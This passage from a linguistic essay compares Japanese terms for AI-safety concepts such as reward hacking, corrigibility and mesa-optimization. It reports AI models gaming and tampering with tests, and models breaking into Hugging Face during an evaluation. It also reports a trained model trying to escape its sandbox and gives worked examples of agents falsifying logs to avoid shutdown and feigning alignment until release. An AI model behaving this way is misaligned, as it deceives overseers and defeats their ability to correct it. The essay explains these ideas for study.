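The loanword also lets writers separate safety research from ethics. Tohoku University's *Mission & Philosophy*, an undated page in Japanese and English that sets out a research centre's aims, has one heading for AI倫理 (AI rinri, "AI ethics") and another for AIセーフティ (AI sēfuti, "AI safety"). Under ethics it lists human dignity, diversity and the seven principles that the Japanese government adopted in 2019, which include privacy and fair competition. Under safety it lists standard technical problems in alignment research: robustness against accidents, avoiding harmful side effects and avoiding what it calls abuse of the reward rules.

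The centre's division is almost the one that MIC's table lacked. However, the English version of the second heading is "AI Safety & Security", so the katakana has not completely removed the old ambiguity, and the government's principle of ensuring security is under ethics.

*The Tokyo Statement*, an undated English-language appeal from the University of Tokyo for international cooperation on AI, asks that AI be "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust" and, as a further requirement, that people develop it "in alignment with the values of the communities" where it will operate. Here "alignment" means respecting local values, and the technical requirements are described in other terms. An English-speaking reader could get the same impression from this statement that MIC's table gives in Japanese.

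Japanese officials have also described loss of control without using *araimento* or the vocabulary of ethics. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funds much of the country's research, mentioned unexpected behaviour and 人間の制御が及ばなくなるリスク (ningen no seigyo ga oyobanaku naru risuku, "the risk that human control will no longer reach"), wording that any newspaper reader could follow. But the agency attributes the risk to advanced AI systems multiplying without order rather than to the goals of any one system.

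The call's stated aim is a society in which people and AI live and work together. Its word for living together is *kyōsei*, which also appears in the name of Tohoku University's research division. Official documents have used the word since at least July 2017, when it appeared in MIC's draft guidelines for AI developers, where the English version has "life in harmony with AI networks". *Kyōsei* describes a desirable state of society, and engineers could not test a particular model for it.

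It is unclear how widely the government's main AI documents use *araimento*. The documents to check are the AI Safety Institute's evaluation guides, the AI Guidelines for Business, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, the AI Basic Plan and any Japanese text of the International AI Safety Report. A definition in the evaluation guides would matter most, because evaluators would have to turn it into tests. If the definition mentioned only human values, they might test a model only for offensive or discriminatory answers. They would also need to check whether a model gives acceptable answers while pursuing a different goal if the definition included the goals that designers and users intend.

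## Words for reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system scores well on the specified reward but defeats its purpose. The main Japanese term is the hybrid 報酬ハッキング (hōshū hakkingu). Japanese newspapers also use the second half, ハッキング, for breaking into computers. This made the term especially awkward in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

### Two rewards that disagree

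In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, the reward, for what it does, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. Developers rarely have a number for what they want, so they use a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, gives several examples, including user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) as a proxy for working code.

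*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares policies, or ways of choosing what to do in each situation, by their expected total reward. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies π₁ and π₂ in the opposite order from the true reward, so that P(π₂) > P(π₁) while T(π₂) < T(π₁), where P is the expected proxy reward and T is the expected true reward.

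Suppose a program has ten bugs and one test for each. The true reward is the number of bugs a model fixes, and the proxy is the number of tests the program then passes.

| Policy | Proxy reward (tests passed) | True reward (faults repaired) |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 4 | 4 |
| Honest repair | 7 | 7 |
| Six repairs, plus stored answers to three other tests | 9 | 6 |
| Stored answers to all ten tests | 10 | 0 |

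Moving from the first policy to honest repair raises both the proxy reward and the true reward. Moving from honest repair to ten stored answers raises the proxy reward from 7 to 10 but lowers the true reward from 7 to 0. The change can also be gradual. If a model stores all the answers with probability p and otherwise repairs honestly, its expected proxy reward is 7 + 3p and its expected true reward is 7 − 7p. At p = 0.5 these are 8.5 and 3.5, and training on the proxy alone would keep increasing p towards 1.

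Blends like this make it very hard for a proxy to be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues found that if a model may use any policy, including those that act partly at random, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, with one exception. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) describes this exception as a proxy that equals the true reward up to scaling. In all other cases, some small shift in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other.

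*Correlated Proxies* considers this standard too restrictive. It also points out that optimizing the exact negative of the true reward would produce terrible results but would arguably not be reward hacking, because the negative was never a good proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the alternative that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

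The two definitions can differ on the programming example, even if the reference policy is the model before training and its test results correlate with its repairs. Storing all ten answers is reward hacking under both definitions, since it yields 0 repairs, compared with 4 for the reference policy. But if a model could store only three answers, training would end with six repairs, which is fewer than honest repair would produce but more than the reference policy makes. The tests would then be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'.

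Neither definition mentions breaking into anything, or even breaking a rule.

### Gaming and tampering

Google DeepMind uses "specification gaming" for a broader phenomenon than reward hacking, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* ("When AI cheats", 2026). The term means satisfying the stated criterion literally without achieving the intended result. In DeepMind's example, an agent was supposed to stack one block on another, and its reward depended on the height of a particular part of the first block. The agent turned that block over instead of stacking it. This was also reward hacking, because the criterion was a reward. An assistant that followed a written instruction too literally could be gaming its specification even if nobody was rewarding it.

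Reward tampering means interfering with whatever measures or delivers the reward. A model that rewrites its tests is tampering, but one that stores answers is not, because it leaves the tests alone. Many writers count both as reward hacking, and Exame's main example is an agent that rewrites its tests. The two need different remedies. Developers can catch stored answers by testing the program on new inputs, but even excellent tests don't help if the model can change them.

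The best Japanese wording for "specification gaming" is 仕様の抜け穴を突く行動 (shiyō no nukeana o tsuku kōdō, "behaviour that exploits loopholes in the specification"), a paraphrase in ASCII.jp's *OpenAIのモデルがテスト中に暴走?* ("Did OpenAI's models run wild during a test?"), from July 2026. However, it is too long to be a convenient name. A literal hybrid, 仕様ゲーミング (shiyō gēmingu, "specification gaming"), would be shorter, but *gēmingu* makes most Japanese readers think of computers and chairs for playing video games. "Reward gaming", an English alternative used in the file name of one copy of the paper by Skalse and colleagues, would pose the same problem.

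Reward tampering doesn't seem to have a settled Japanese name. One candidate is 報酬改ざん (*hōshū kaizan*, "reward falsification"), since *kaizan* is the usual newspaper word for doctoring documents or data. *RLにおける報酬ハッキング* ("Reward hacking in RL"), an undated page from Unsloth, a company that makes software for training language models, uses the more neutral verb 改変する (*kaihen suru*, "to alter") for a model changing its unit tests. It treats this as an example of *hōshū hakkingu* and gives it no separate name.

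### The hybrid and its rivals

*Hōshū* is the standard word for "reward" in Japanese writing on reinforcement learning, so the hybrid *hōshū hakkingu* clearly belongs with terms such as 報酬関数 (*hōshū kansū*, "reward function"). Outside the field, *hōshū* mostly means payment for services, such as a lawyer's fee or a director's salary, so a newcomer might think *hōshū hakkingu* is a kind of payroll fraud.

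The all-katakana リワードハッキング (riwādo hakkingu, "reward hacking") would lose the connection with the reward function. It also has a misleading association, because Japanese consumers know *riwādo* from hotel and coffee-chain loyalty schemes. None of the Japanese pages discussed here uses this form.

Among these sources, the earliest dated use of the hybrid term is ASCII's, from July 2026. The term is very probably older, since ASCII doesn't present it as new. Japanese research papers are the obvious place to look for earlier examples. Unsloth defines the term as learning a trick or loophole that increases the reward without doing the real task, and explains it with the everyday verb ごまかす (gomakasu, "to fudge"). The Unsloth page has an unclosed quotation mark and looks like a machine translation, so its wording may not be a Japanese writer's choice.

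English speakers use "reward hack" as a verb, as Rogero does. Japanese forms the verb by adding *suru* ("do") to the noun *hōshū hakkingu*, and the negative is also regular. HeadTopics' *AI報酬ハッキングの深刻化とアライメント課題の根本的難題* ("AI reward hacking grows more serious, and the fundamental difficulty of alignment"), an undated summary of a WIRED Japan article, describes researchers telling a model not to "do *hōshū hakkingu*". The same page uses a shorter noun, 報酬ハック (hōshū hakku, "reward hack"), for elite university students' use of AI to help write their papers.

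This shorter noun may be the better choice. Japanese has borrowed "life hack" as ライフハック (raifu hakku), meaning harmless tips for saving time or effort, so *hakku* can suggest a clever shortcut more easily than *hakkingu*. But HeadTopics is weak evidence that journalists use the shorter noun. Its summary was probably generated automatically, since one sentence contains a stray English adjective, and the wording may not be WIRED's.

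### What *hakkingu* suggests

A newspaper reader who meets *hōshū hakkingu* for the first time could wrongly think that somebody is attacking the reward, perhaps an outsider trying to sabotage the training, or that the AI system is breaking into computers to obtain a reward. In both cases the natural response would be better security, such as stronger passwords and tighter access controls.

Security measures would not prevent the stored answers in the programming example, because the model has permission to write the program and the program it writes passes the tests. The tests are an inadequate measure, so the developers need a better one or some way to inspect the work behind the score. Exame similarly attributes reward hacking to a badly specified task or a gap in the evaluation, and adds that the English phrase does not imply a human intention to cheat.

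The paraphrases don't suggest a break-in. "Loophole" is particularly good because a person who uses a tax loophole follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. *Gomakasu* is easier to understand but sounds more dishonest, which fits some cases better than others.

English speakers can misread "hacking" too, since news reports usually use it for computer crime. But they also know "life hacks" and talk about hacking their sleep or a game, so the innocent sense is more familiar to them than to most Japanese readers. Japanese programmers know this sense, and some prefer クラッキング (kurakkingu, "cracking") for malicious intrusion, but the general press has not adopted the distinction. The misreading is therefore probably more common in Japanese, although only a test with readers could confirm this.

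### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. ASCII reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. In August METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, concluded that the models had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored.

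On either account, the agents were hacking in the criminal sense to do something close to, but not exactly, reward hacking, because a test score isn't necessarily a reward that changes the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* uses the careful phrase "reward-hacking-like evaluation gaming". Hacking was also the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure, so a Japanese journalist could have needed *hakkingu* for the crime, the reward hacking and the skill in one article.

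AFP's *前代未聞のサイバー被害 オープンAIのAIモデルが自律的にハッキング* ("Unprecedented cyber damage: OpenAI's AI models hack autonomously"), published in Japanese on 22 July, uses ハッキング (hakkingu, "hacking") for both the skill and the break-in. For the attempt to beat the test, it uses the everyday word ずる (zuru, "cheating"). This distinguishes the attempt from the break-in, but a reader would not learn that researchers already had a name for this kind of problem.

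ASCII, by contrast, called the break-in 不正アクセス (fusei akusesu, "unauthorized access") and used *hakkingu* only in *hōshū hakkingu*. It compared the models to a pupil who slips out of an exam to look for the model answers, and called the incident an extreme example of *hōshū hakkingu* or of exploiting loopholes in the specification. It explained both as pursuing a given goal by means that nobody had intended. This is the clearest of the Japanese accounts, but readers who first learn the term from it may well conclude that reward hacking always involves a break-in.

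Other outlets used several names for the intrusion:

- 攻撃 (kōgeki, "attack") is in the headline of クラウド Watch's *試験中のAIが実企業を攻撃 OpenAIとAnthropicの両社に共通する“落とし穴”* (2026) ("AI under test attacks real companies: a pitfall common to OpenAI and Anthropic"), dated 3 August. The page's description says that the systems mistook real targets for part of an exercise, which is a different explanation from reward hacking.
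- 不正侵入 (fusei shinnyū, "unauthorized intrusion") appears in Newsweek Japan's *AIが勝手にハッキングを始めた* (2026) ("AI started hacking on its own"), dated 5 August, as another name for the *hakkingu* in the headline. The article's English title, "When a Test Is Not a Test", doesn't mention hacking.
- AI暴走事故 (AI bōsō jiko, "AI runaway accident") is the name in ITmedia's *OpenAI幹部が明かす“AI暴走事故”の教訓* (2026) ("An OpenAI executive on the lessons of the 'AI runaway accident'"), dated 13 October. Its description uses 侵入事案 (shinnyū jian, "intrusion case").

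*Bōsō*, which AFP and ASCII also used, describes a car or a crowd that is out of control. It conveys the danger but makes reward hacking harder to understand. A runaway car has stopped responding to its driver, whereas a reward-hacking model responds very closely to the score its developers chose. Readers who picture a runaway machine will probably look for a failure in the controls and may overlook what the test was rewarding.

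English-language journalists faced the same choice of words. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat*, from July 2026, uses "hacked" for the break-in and "cheat" for the test, the same division that AFP made in Japanese. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, from August, uses both senses of "hack": it says the models "hacked into" Hugging Face and later defines "reward hacking". Infosecurity Magazine conflates the two senses by calling Hugging Face "the victim of reward hacking behavior". Hugging Face was the victim of the intrusion, while reward hacking normally misleads the developers.

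According to NDTV, AI researchers use "cheating" for actions outside the scope of a task as well as those its rules forbid. This definition covers both searching the internet for ready-made answers and attacking systems outside the test. *Zuru* could cover the same range in Japanese, but it suggests that the cheater knows the rules, whereas a model that stores test answers may be following every rule it has.

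The two senses of hacking may also be connected in practice. Exame describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also tried to leave an isolated environment and obtain login credentials. Anthropic had set up the experiment to study such behaviour, so it doesn't show that ordinary models do this. But if the result holds more widely, a reader who mistakes *hōshū hakkingu* for computer intrusion would still be right to worry that reward hacking can lead to intrusion.

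## Words for corrigibility and mesa-optimization

"Corrigibility" and "mesa-optimization" are difficult words even in English. Most English speakers know "incorrigible" from phrases such as "an incorrigible liar", but they rarely use its opposite. Five researchers coined "mesa-optimization" in 2019. A Japanese translator therefore gets little help from what the English words suggest, and has to decide which part of each definition the Japanese term should convey.

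### The shutdown button

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute released its paper on corrigibility in October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014). The workshop version by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), *Corrigibility*, calls an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". This includes at least four things:

- The agent tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
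- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, and creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

These conditions are hard to meet because an agent with a goal usually has a reason to protect that goal. The agent will achieve more of its goal if it is still pursuing it tomorrow. It doesn't have to fear death or dislike its programmers. Even if it knows that they meant to give it a different goal, it will judge any proposed change by the goal it has now.

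Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse gets one point for each order it ships, and will ship ten if nobody stops it. There is a 50% chance that its programmers will press a shutdown button before it ships anything. If they do, the agent gets s points for shutting down and fewer for anything else, so it always obeys the button. But the agent acts first. It can work normally, falsify its error log to reassure the programmers, or stage an accident to alarm them. Either trick takes the time needed to ship one order.

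| First action | Orders if left running | Chance of shutdown | Expected points | s = 0 | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5s | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Falsify the log | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1s | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Stage an accident | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9s | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent falsifies the log if s is below 7.75 and stages an accident if s is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown when the reward for it is too low, and to cause shutdown when the reward is too high. In a model this simple, they can remove both incentives by making shutdown worth as much as the best outcome of staying on, which is 10 here. But there is little room for error, because if each trick lost the agent only a tenth of an order, s would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025.

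Even with s at exactly 10, the agent would not meet all four conditions. It would be indifferent to the button, so if the button broke, it would not give up a single order to repair it. Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal met all their requirements. More than a decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds no earlier work that specifies goals both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It says its own method can make nearly any goal corrigible without reducing performance.

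The warehouse agent shuts down whenever somebody presses the button. At s = 0 it is still incorrigible, because it lies to stop people from pressing the button. A Japanese term that describes only whether people can turn the agent off will not cover this kind of incorrigibility.

### Correctable and corrigible

The obvious Japanese translations of "corrigibility" miss its meaning. They mean that somebody can correct the system. Soares and colleagues call such a system "correctable", and they apply the word to the AI systems of their time because programmers could simply stop and modify them. A weak system that tried to hide its faults and failed would also be correctable, but not corrigible.

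The table compares five possible nouns and the established policy word for controllability. The judgements are based on ordinary usage.

| Form | Reading and literal sense | What readers may think of | Says the agent does not resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 修正可能性 | shūsei kanōsei, "possibility of amendment" | Software fixes, revised plans | No |
| 矯正可能性 | kyōsei kanōsei, "possibility of straightening" | Young offenders, dental braces | No |
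| 訂正可能性 | teisei kanōsei, "possibility of correcting an error" | Newspaper corrections, a book by Azuma Hiroki | No |
| 可修正性 | ka-shūsei-sei, "amendability" | Control engineering | No |
| コリジビリティ | korijibiriti, "corrigibility" | Collisions | No |
| 制御可能性 | seigyo kanōsei, "possibility of control" | AI policy | No |

*Shūsei kanōsei* is probably the best of the five nouns for corrigibility, because programmers use *shūsei* to mean fixing a bug. *Kanōsei* can mean "-ability", but in newspapers it usually means likelihood, so a headline about an AI system's *shūsei kanōsei* might seem to be about the chance of an update. The negative, 修正不可能 (*shūsei fukanō*, "impossible to amend"), is also misleading because it means that nobody can correct the system, whereas people may easily overpower an incorrigible one.

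*Ka-shūsei-sei* avoids the confusion with likelihood. It follows the pattern of 可制御性 (ka-seigyo-sei, "controllability"), the control engineering term for whether suitable inputs can bring a system from any state to any other. This resemblance makes the word look precise and technical, but also draws attention again to what an operator can do.

*Kyōsei kanōsei* already has a meaning in Japanese juvenile law, where it refers to whether treatment could stop a young offender from reoffending. This is closer to corrigibility in one respect, because the court is considering the offender's character. But a teenager may resist treatment throughout and still reform. The word also suggests force, especially in speech, because it sounds the same as 強制 (kyōsei, "compulsion"). Another word with the same sound is the *kyōsei* that means "living together", which Tohoku University uses in the name of its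 AI research division.

The katakana *korijibiriti* has almost no competing uses, so it would be easy to search for if writers agreed on the spelling. Its opening resembles コリジョン (korijon, "collision"), which baseball fans know from the rule on home-plate collisions and game programmers know from collision detection. Newcomers would find no other clue in the loanword, so writers would have to define it.

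A noun for non-resistance would need to describe the agent's behaviour. One candidate is 修正受容性 (shūsei juyōsei, "acceptance of amendment"), which covers the first of the four conditions well but not honesty or repairing the button. 従順性 (jūjunsei, "docility") would be too strong, because a docile agent does whatever anybody tells it, while a corrigible one could refuse to write the swindler's letters as long as it did not obstruct correction.

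### Azuma's *teisei kanōsei*

*Teisei* is the usual word for correcting a mistake in something written or said, as when a newspaper corrects a name. It would otherwise be a reasonable choice for corrigibility, but the philosopher Azuma Hiroki already used the word in the title of his 2023 book, 訂正可能性の哲学 (Teisei kanōsei no tetsugaku, "The philosophy of correctability").

The publisher describes the English edition, Azuma's *Philosophy of Correctability*, as a rethinking of openness and closedness in politics. Azuma questions the Western habit of opposing an open civil society to a closed family, and uses Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a group share overlapping likenesses but no single common feature. He argues that a community can last because its members keep correcting their understanding of its rules. They can change a rule and sincerely say that the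 new version is what the community has always stood for.

In Azuma's sense, members of a community correct it themselves, whereas in the AI sense the correction comes from outside and the system allows it. A reader who knew the book might therefore expect an AI system with *teisei kanōsei* to revise its own rules. Such a system could be dangerous, since it could reinterpret the rules to avoid correction.

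A search would not easily separate the two senses, because part of Azuma's book criticizes handing democratic decisions to AI. Adding "AI" to a search for *teisei kanōsei* would still bring up pages about the book. The English edition avoids the overlap by using "correctability". nishio's *Philosophy of Correctability*, a DeepL translation of a Japanese reader's notes, uses the same word. Soares and colleagues contrast nearly the same word with "corrigible", so English has separate words for two ideas that *teisei kanōsei* would cover.

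### Controllability

Japanese officials already had a related term, *seigyo kanōsei* (controllability), under which the communications ministry listed measures such as supervision and shutdown. A system can be controllable without being corrigible, or the reverse, though readers could easily take corrigibility for a technical name for controllability.

A system that wants to escape but cannot, because its developers built strong enough barriers, is controllable but not corrigible. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build such a system. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They think penalties for deception would be no better, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of misleading its programmers that the penalties did not cover.

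The reverse case is a trading program that doesn't resist being turned off but can lose a lot of money in the second before anyone reacts. It could be perfectly corrigible, but its owners would not control it. Officials who test only for *seigyo kanōsei* might therefore build a faster emergency stop, which would help with the trading program but not with an agent that falsifies its error log.

### A glossary and a news report

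Of the five nouns for corrigibility, only *shūsei kanōsei* is clearly attested in the AI sense, and the evidence is weak. It heads an undated entry in the SEOFAI glossary, which is half in English and half in Japanese and sometimes switches language mid-sentence. For example, the English definition in the site's entry for *intelligence explosion* begins with "An" followed by the Japanese for "intelligence explosion". Translation software probably produced both entries, so the entry for corrigibility does not show that any Japanese writer chose *shūsei kanōsei*. Researchers may well use it, or one of the other nouns, in papers and talks.

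The SEOFAI entry also describes corrigibility differently, as a system accepting corrections from its users and noticing and adjusting for its own mistakes, and it recommends feedback loops. Some researchers use "corrigibility" for learning from corrective feedback, but Soares and colleagues give an example of why this is not enough. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might be eager to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more. It would accept feedback, as the entry requires, but it would resist being turned off to stop it from drugging people, so nobody could safely correct its goal.

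A Japanese news report comes much closer to the original idea by using a verb phrase instead of a noun. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」の新たな“憲法”を公開* ("Anthropic publishes a new 'constitution' for its AI model Claude", 22 January 2026) summarizes the document that sets out the model's intended values. It explains the first value, being broadly safe, as AIを監督する人間の適切な仕組みを損なわない (AI o kantoku suru ningen no tekisetsu na shikumi o sokonawanai, "does not impair the proper human arrangements for supervising AI").

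*Sokonau* ("to impair") is an ordinary verb, often used of health or a reputation, and its negative expresses what the nouns leave out. Falsifying an error log would impair supervision even if the agent later shut down when someone pressed the button. The phrase does not include a duty to help with repairs, and it is too long to serve as a name. But a journalist could use it to explain *shūsei kanōsei* when the term first appears.

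### A model with its own objective

An agent could also get a goal that nobody gave it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for one way this might happen.

Training a neural network is a form of optimization, in which an algorithm searches through possible settings of the network for those that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call this algorithm the base optimizer. The goal it scores against, such as low error for an image classifier, is the base objective. Trained networks, including image classifiers, usually don't search for anything themselves. If training instead produces a network that compares possible actions and picks the best for some objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

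In *Mesa-Optimization*, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom illustrate this with evolution. Natural selection optimizes for reproductive fitness, and it produced humans, who are also optimizers. People plan carefully for all sorts of ends, and many use contraception, so their objectives clearly differ from the one natural selection optimized for.

A maze program can show where the different alignment problems arise. Suppose developers reward the program for reaching the exit, and every training maze happens to have a green exit door. The program learns to plan routes. Its objective might be to reach the exit or to reach something green, but the developers could not tell which from its score, because it would solve every training maze either way. After release, it enters a maze with a grey exit door and a green plant in one corner. If its objective is to reach something green, it uses its skill at planning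 routes to get to the plant efficiently instead of the exit.

Inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective, which it does not in this example. Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what the developers want. If they had wanted the walls left intact but rewarded only speed, a program that broke through them to get out would show a failure of outer alignment, even if its objective matched the reward exactly.

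In deceptive alignment, the model's objective differs from the base objective, but the model behaves during training as if the two were the same. Suppose the maze program's objective is to reach green plants, and it correctly predicts that its developers will retrain it if it misses an exit. It has ten training mazes left and expects ninety more after release, with a plant in each. If it goes straight for the first plant, it gets one before the developers change its objective. If it heads for the exit in all ten training mazes and for the plants after release, it gets ninety. This strategy works only if the program's objective includes plants it will reach after training and the program can detect when training is over.

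Such a program would also be incorrigible, since it would be deceiving its developers to avoid correction. Soares and colleagues described a very similar case before anyone used the term "mesa-optimizer", and linked it to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

### What *mesa* suggests

The prefix "mesa-" is meant to be the opposite of "meta-". *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains that going meta means going up a level, so going mesa would mean going down one, though it notes that nobody says "go mesa". In modern Greek, *mesa* means "inside", which would suit a model with an objective inside it, but most English speakers know the word only as the name for a flat-topped hill.

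Japanese readers may know メサ (mesa, "mesa") from school geography as the same kind of hill. The wordplay survives in katakana because メタ (meta, "meta") differs by only one character. But *meta* is very familiar from words such as "metadata" and "metaverse" and from the company that owns Facebook, so a reader could easily take *mesa* for a misprint, and a search engine might correct it.

The grammar of the hybrid term メサ最適化 (mesa saitekika, "mesa optimization") is also misleading. *Saitekika* is the standard word for optimization, and a noun placed before it usually names the thing being optimized, as in 経路最適化 (keiro saitekika, "route optimization"). A reader would naturally take *mesa saitekika* to mean optimizing a mesa. English has such compounds too, but the hyphen in "mesa-optimization" at least suggests that "mesa" is a prefix.

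メサオプティマイザー (mesa oputimaizā, "mesa-optimizer") makes it clear that something is doing the optimizing. However, machine-learning engineers already use *oputimaizā* for the algorithm that trains a network, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer, so an engineer might mistake a mesa-optimizer for the base optimizer. Many engineers also leave out the final long-vowel mark, which splits search results between two spellings.

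A paraphrase with "inner", 内部最適化 (naibu saitekika, "internal optimization"), is easier to read but not much clearer. It sounds like improving the inside of something, and web marketers use it for changes to a site's own pages that raise its search ranking. A paraphrase with "learned", 学習された最適化器 (gakushū sareta saitekikaki, "learned optimizer"), is better because it makes clear that training produced the optimizer, and it follows the English paper's title. Specialists may still misunderstand it, because "learned optimizer" also means a network that researchers deliberately train to train other networks.

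For most readers, the clearest wording would be 学習済みモデル自身の目的 (gakushū-zumi moderu jishin no mokuteki, "the trained model's own objective"). It translates "mesa-objective" rather than "mesa-optimization", but the objective is what people need to worry about. Japanese AI writers also already use all of the words in it.

### Inner and deceptive alignment in Japanese

The usual Japanese for inner alignment is *naibu araimento*. Wikipedia and IBM define it differently, and Wikipedia's definition is closer to Hubinger and colleagues'. *Naibu* also often refers to the inside of an organization, as in 内部統制 (naibu tōsei, "internal control"), a company's checks on its own conduct and accounts, so a newcomer could take *naibu araimento* to mean alignment work done in-house. The loanword インナー (innā, "inner") would be worse, because in Japanese shops it means underwear.

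A literal rendering of deceptive alignment is 欺瞞的アライメント (*giman-teki araimento*). *Giman* is a bookish word for deception, and its second character is outside the government's list for general use, so newspapers tend to write that character in hiragana. Like the English term, the phrase sounds as if an aligned system were deceiving someone, when the system is not aligned.

偽装アライメント (*gisō araimento*, "disguised alignment") would make the pretence more obvious. Japanese newspapers use *gisō* for scandals in which companies mislabel where their food comes from, so a reader would understand that a model with *gisō araimento* only appears to be aligned.

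There is no confirmed and dated example of a Japanese writer using either of these renderings, *mesa saitekika*, or *mesa oputimaizā*, although researchers who read the English papers have probably used some of them. Examples may be missing only because such discussions are hard to find. Rice's *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* left open whether there were any online discussions of AI safety in Japanese.

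In the 2017 edition of Bostrom's book, Kurahone used the idiom *menjū fukuhai* ("face obeys, belly disobeys") for the treacherous turn. The idiom describes a continuing state, so it fits deceptive alignment well but fits the treacherous turn, which is an event, badly. The maze program is deceptively aligned while it heads for the exit even though its goal is the plant, and the treacherous turn is the moment after release when it changes course. The idiom also suggests a resentful subordinate, which the program need not be, but Japanese readers who saw it as an explanation next to *giman-teki araimento* would learn more from it than most English speakers learn from the English term.

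## Evidence on whether word choice changed what readers understood

The idea that Japanese wording hid the technical side of alignment combines three claims: Japanese readers found the terms hard to understand, they thought the subject was a set of ethical slogans, and they thought so because of the wording. The first two could be true without the third. A reader might not understand *araimento* but still learn from the rest of an article that researchers are working on a technical problem. Another might learn only a slogan because the article contained nothing else.

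None of the surveys discussed here tested an alignment term, so the evidence is indirect. An experiment could test the claims directly by giving three groups of similar readers the same short article, with alignment expressed as *araimento* for one group, *seigō* for another and a plain phrase for the third. Researchers would then describe the maze program that heads for green objects instead of exits, and ask readers whether the article was about problems of this kind. With about 390 readers in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% correct answers, at the usual 5% significance level. It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

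### Loanwords that people hear but don't understand

The best evidence that loanwords are hard to understand comes from the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (NINJAL), a public research institute. Its loanword committee worked from August 2002 to March 2006, according to the preface to NINJAL's 2007 report, and published four sets of proposals for making difficult loanwords clearer. For example, it recommended replacing アウトソーシング (autosōshingu, "outsourcing") with 外部委託 (gaibu itaku, "entrusting to outsiders"). In the fourth set (2006), the committee remarked that writers of white papers and newspapers seemed to put their own convenience before their readers' understanding.

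To find out which words needed replacing, interviewers asked people whether they had heard, understood and used each word. Tanaka (2007), in *外来語の定着度データの分析* ("An analysis of data on how established loanwords are"), examined the answers for 398 words. The share of people who said they understood a word was below a quarter for 183 words and reached three-quarters for only 49. Some words were widely heard but poorly understood. For example, 62.7% of people had heard アセスメント (asesumento, "assessment"), but only 17.0% said they understood it. Understanding also varied greatly with age. Among people in their twenties, 73.9% said they understood ダウンロード (daunrōdo, "download"), compared with 3.2% of those aged 70 or over.

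Many of these words are much better known today. Tanaka, Kuya and Aizawa (2024), in *現代日本語における外来語使用実態調査（2023年2月調査）の概要と分析事例* ("Overview and sample analyses of the February 2023 survey of loanword use"), compared the old results with those of a postal survey that 1,486 of 3,600 people answered. Comprehension had risen for all 12 words they could compare, but by very different amounts. The table shows five of these words.

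| Loanword | Heard, 2002–04 | Heard, 2023 | Understood, 2002–04 | Understood, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ハザードマップ (hazādo mappu, "hazard map") | 34.6% | 96.7% | 20.3% | 94.0% |
| スキル (sukiru, "skill") | 45.2% | 93.9% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| ビジョン (bijon, "vision") | 84.1% | 94.1% | 61.6% | 79.5% |
| コンセンサス (konsensasu, "consensus") | 47.5% | 63.3% | 24.0% | 42.8% |
| スキーム (sukīmu, "scheme") | 19.6% | 44.5% | 10.4% | 25.8% |

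The increases in comprehension are probably exaggerated. The earlier interviewers asked whether people understood a word, while the 2023 questionnaire gave a Japanese equivalent and asked whether they knew the word could mean that. Someone unsure about *sukīmu* could recognize the answer in the question. However, the question about whether people had heard the word didn't change, and those figures rose too.

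An opaque loanword can therefore become familiar, at least when people keep meeting it. Local governments send hazard maps to households, so residents can see what *hazādo mappu* refers to. コンプライアンス (*konpuraiansu*, "compliance") is closer to alignment because it is abstract and has a moral flavour. Only 5.7% of people understood it in the first survey. *外来語ウォッチング* ("Loanword watching"), Aizawa's 2014 follow-up on 30 of the words, found that *konpuraiansu* was one of the six whose recognition had risen most sharply. *Asesumento* was the only one of the 30 whose recognition had not risen.

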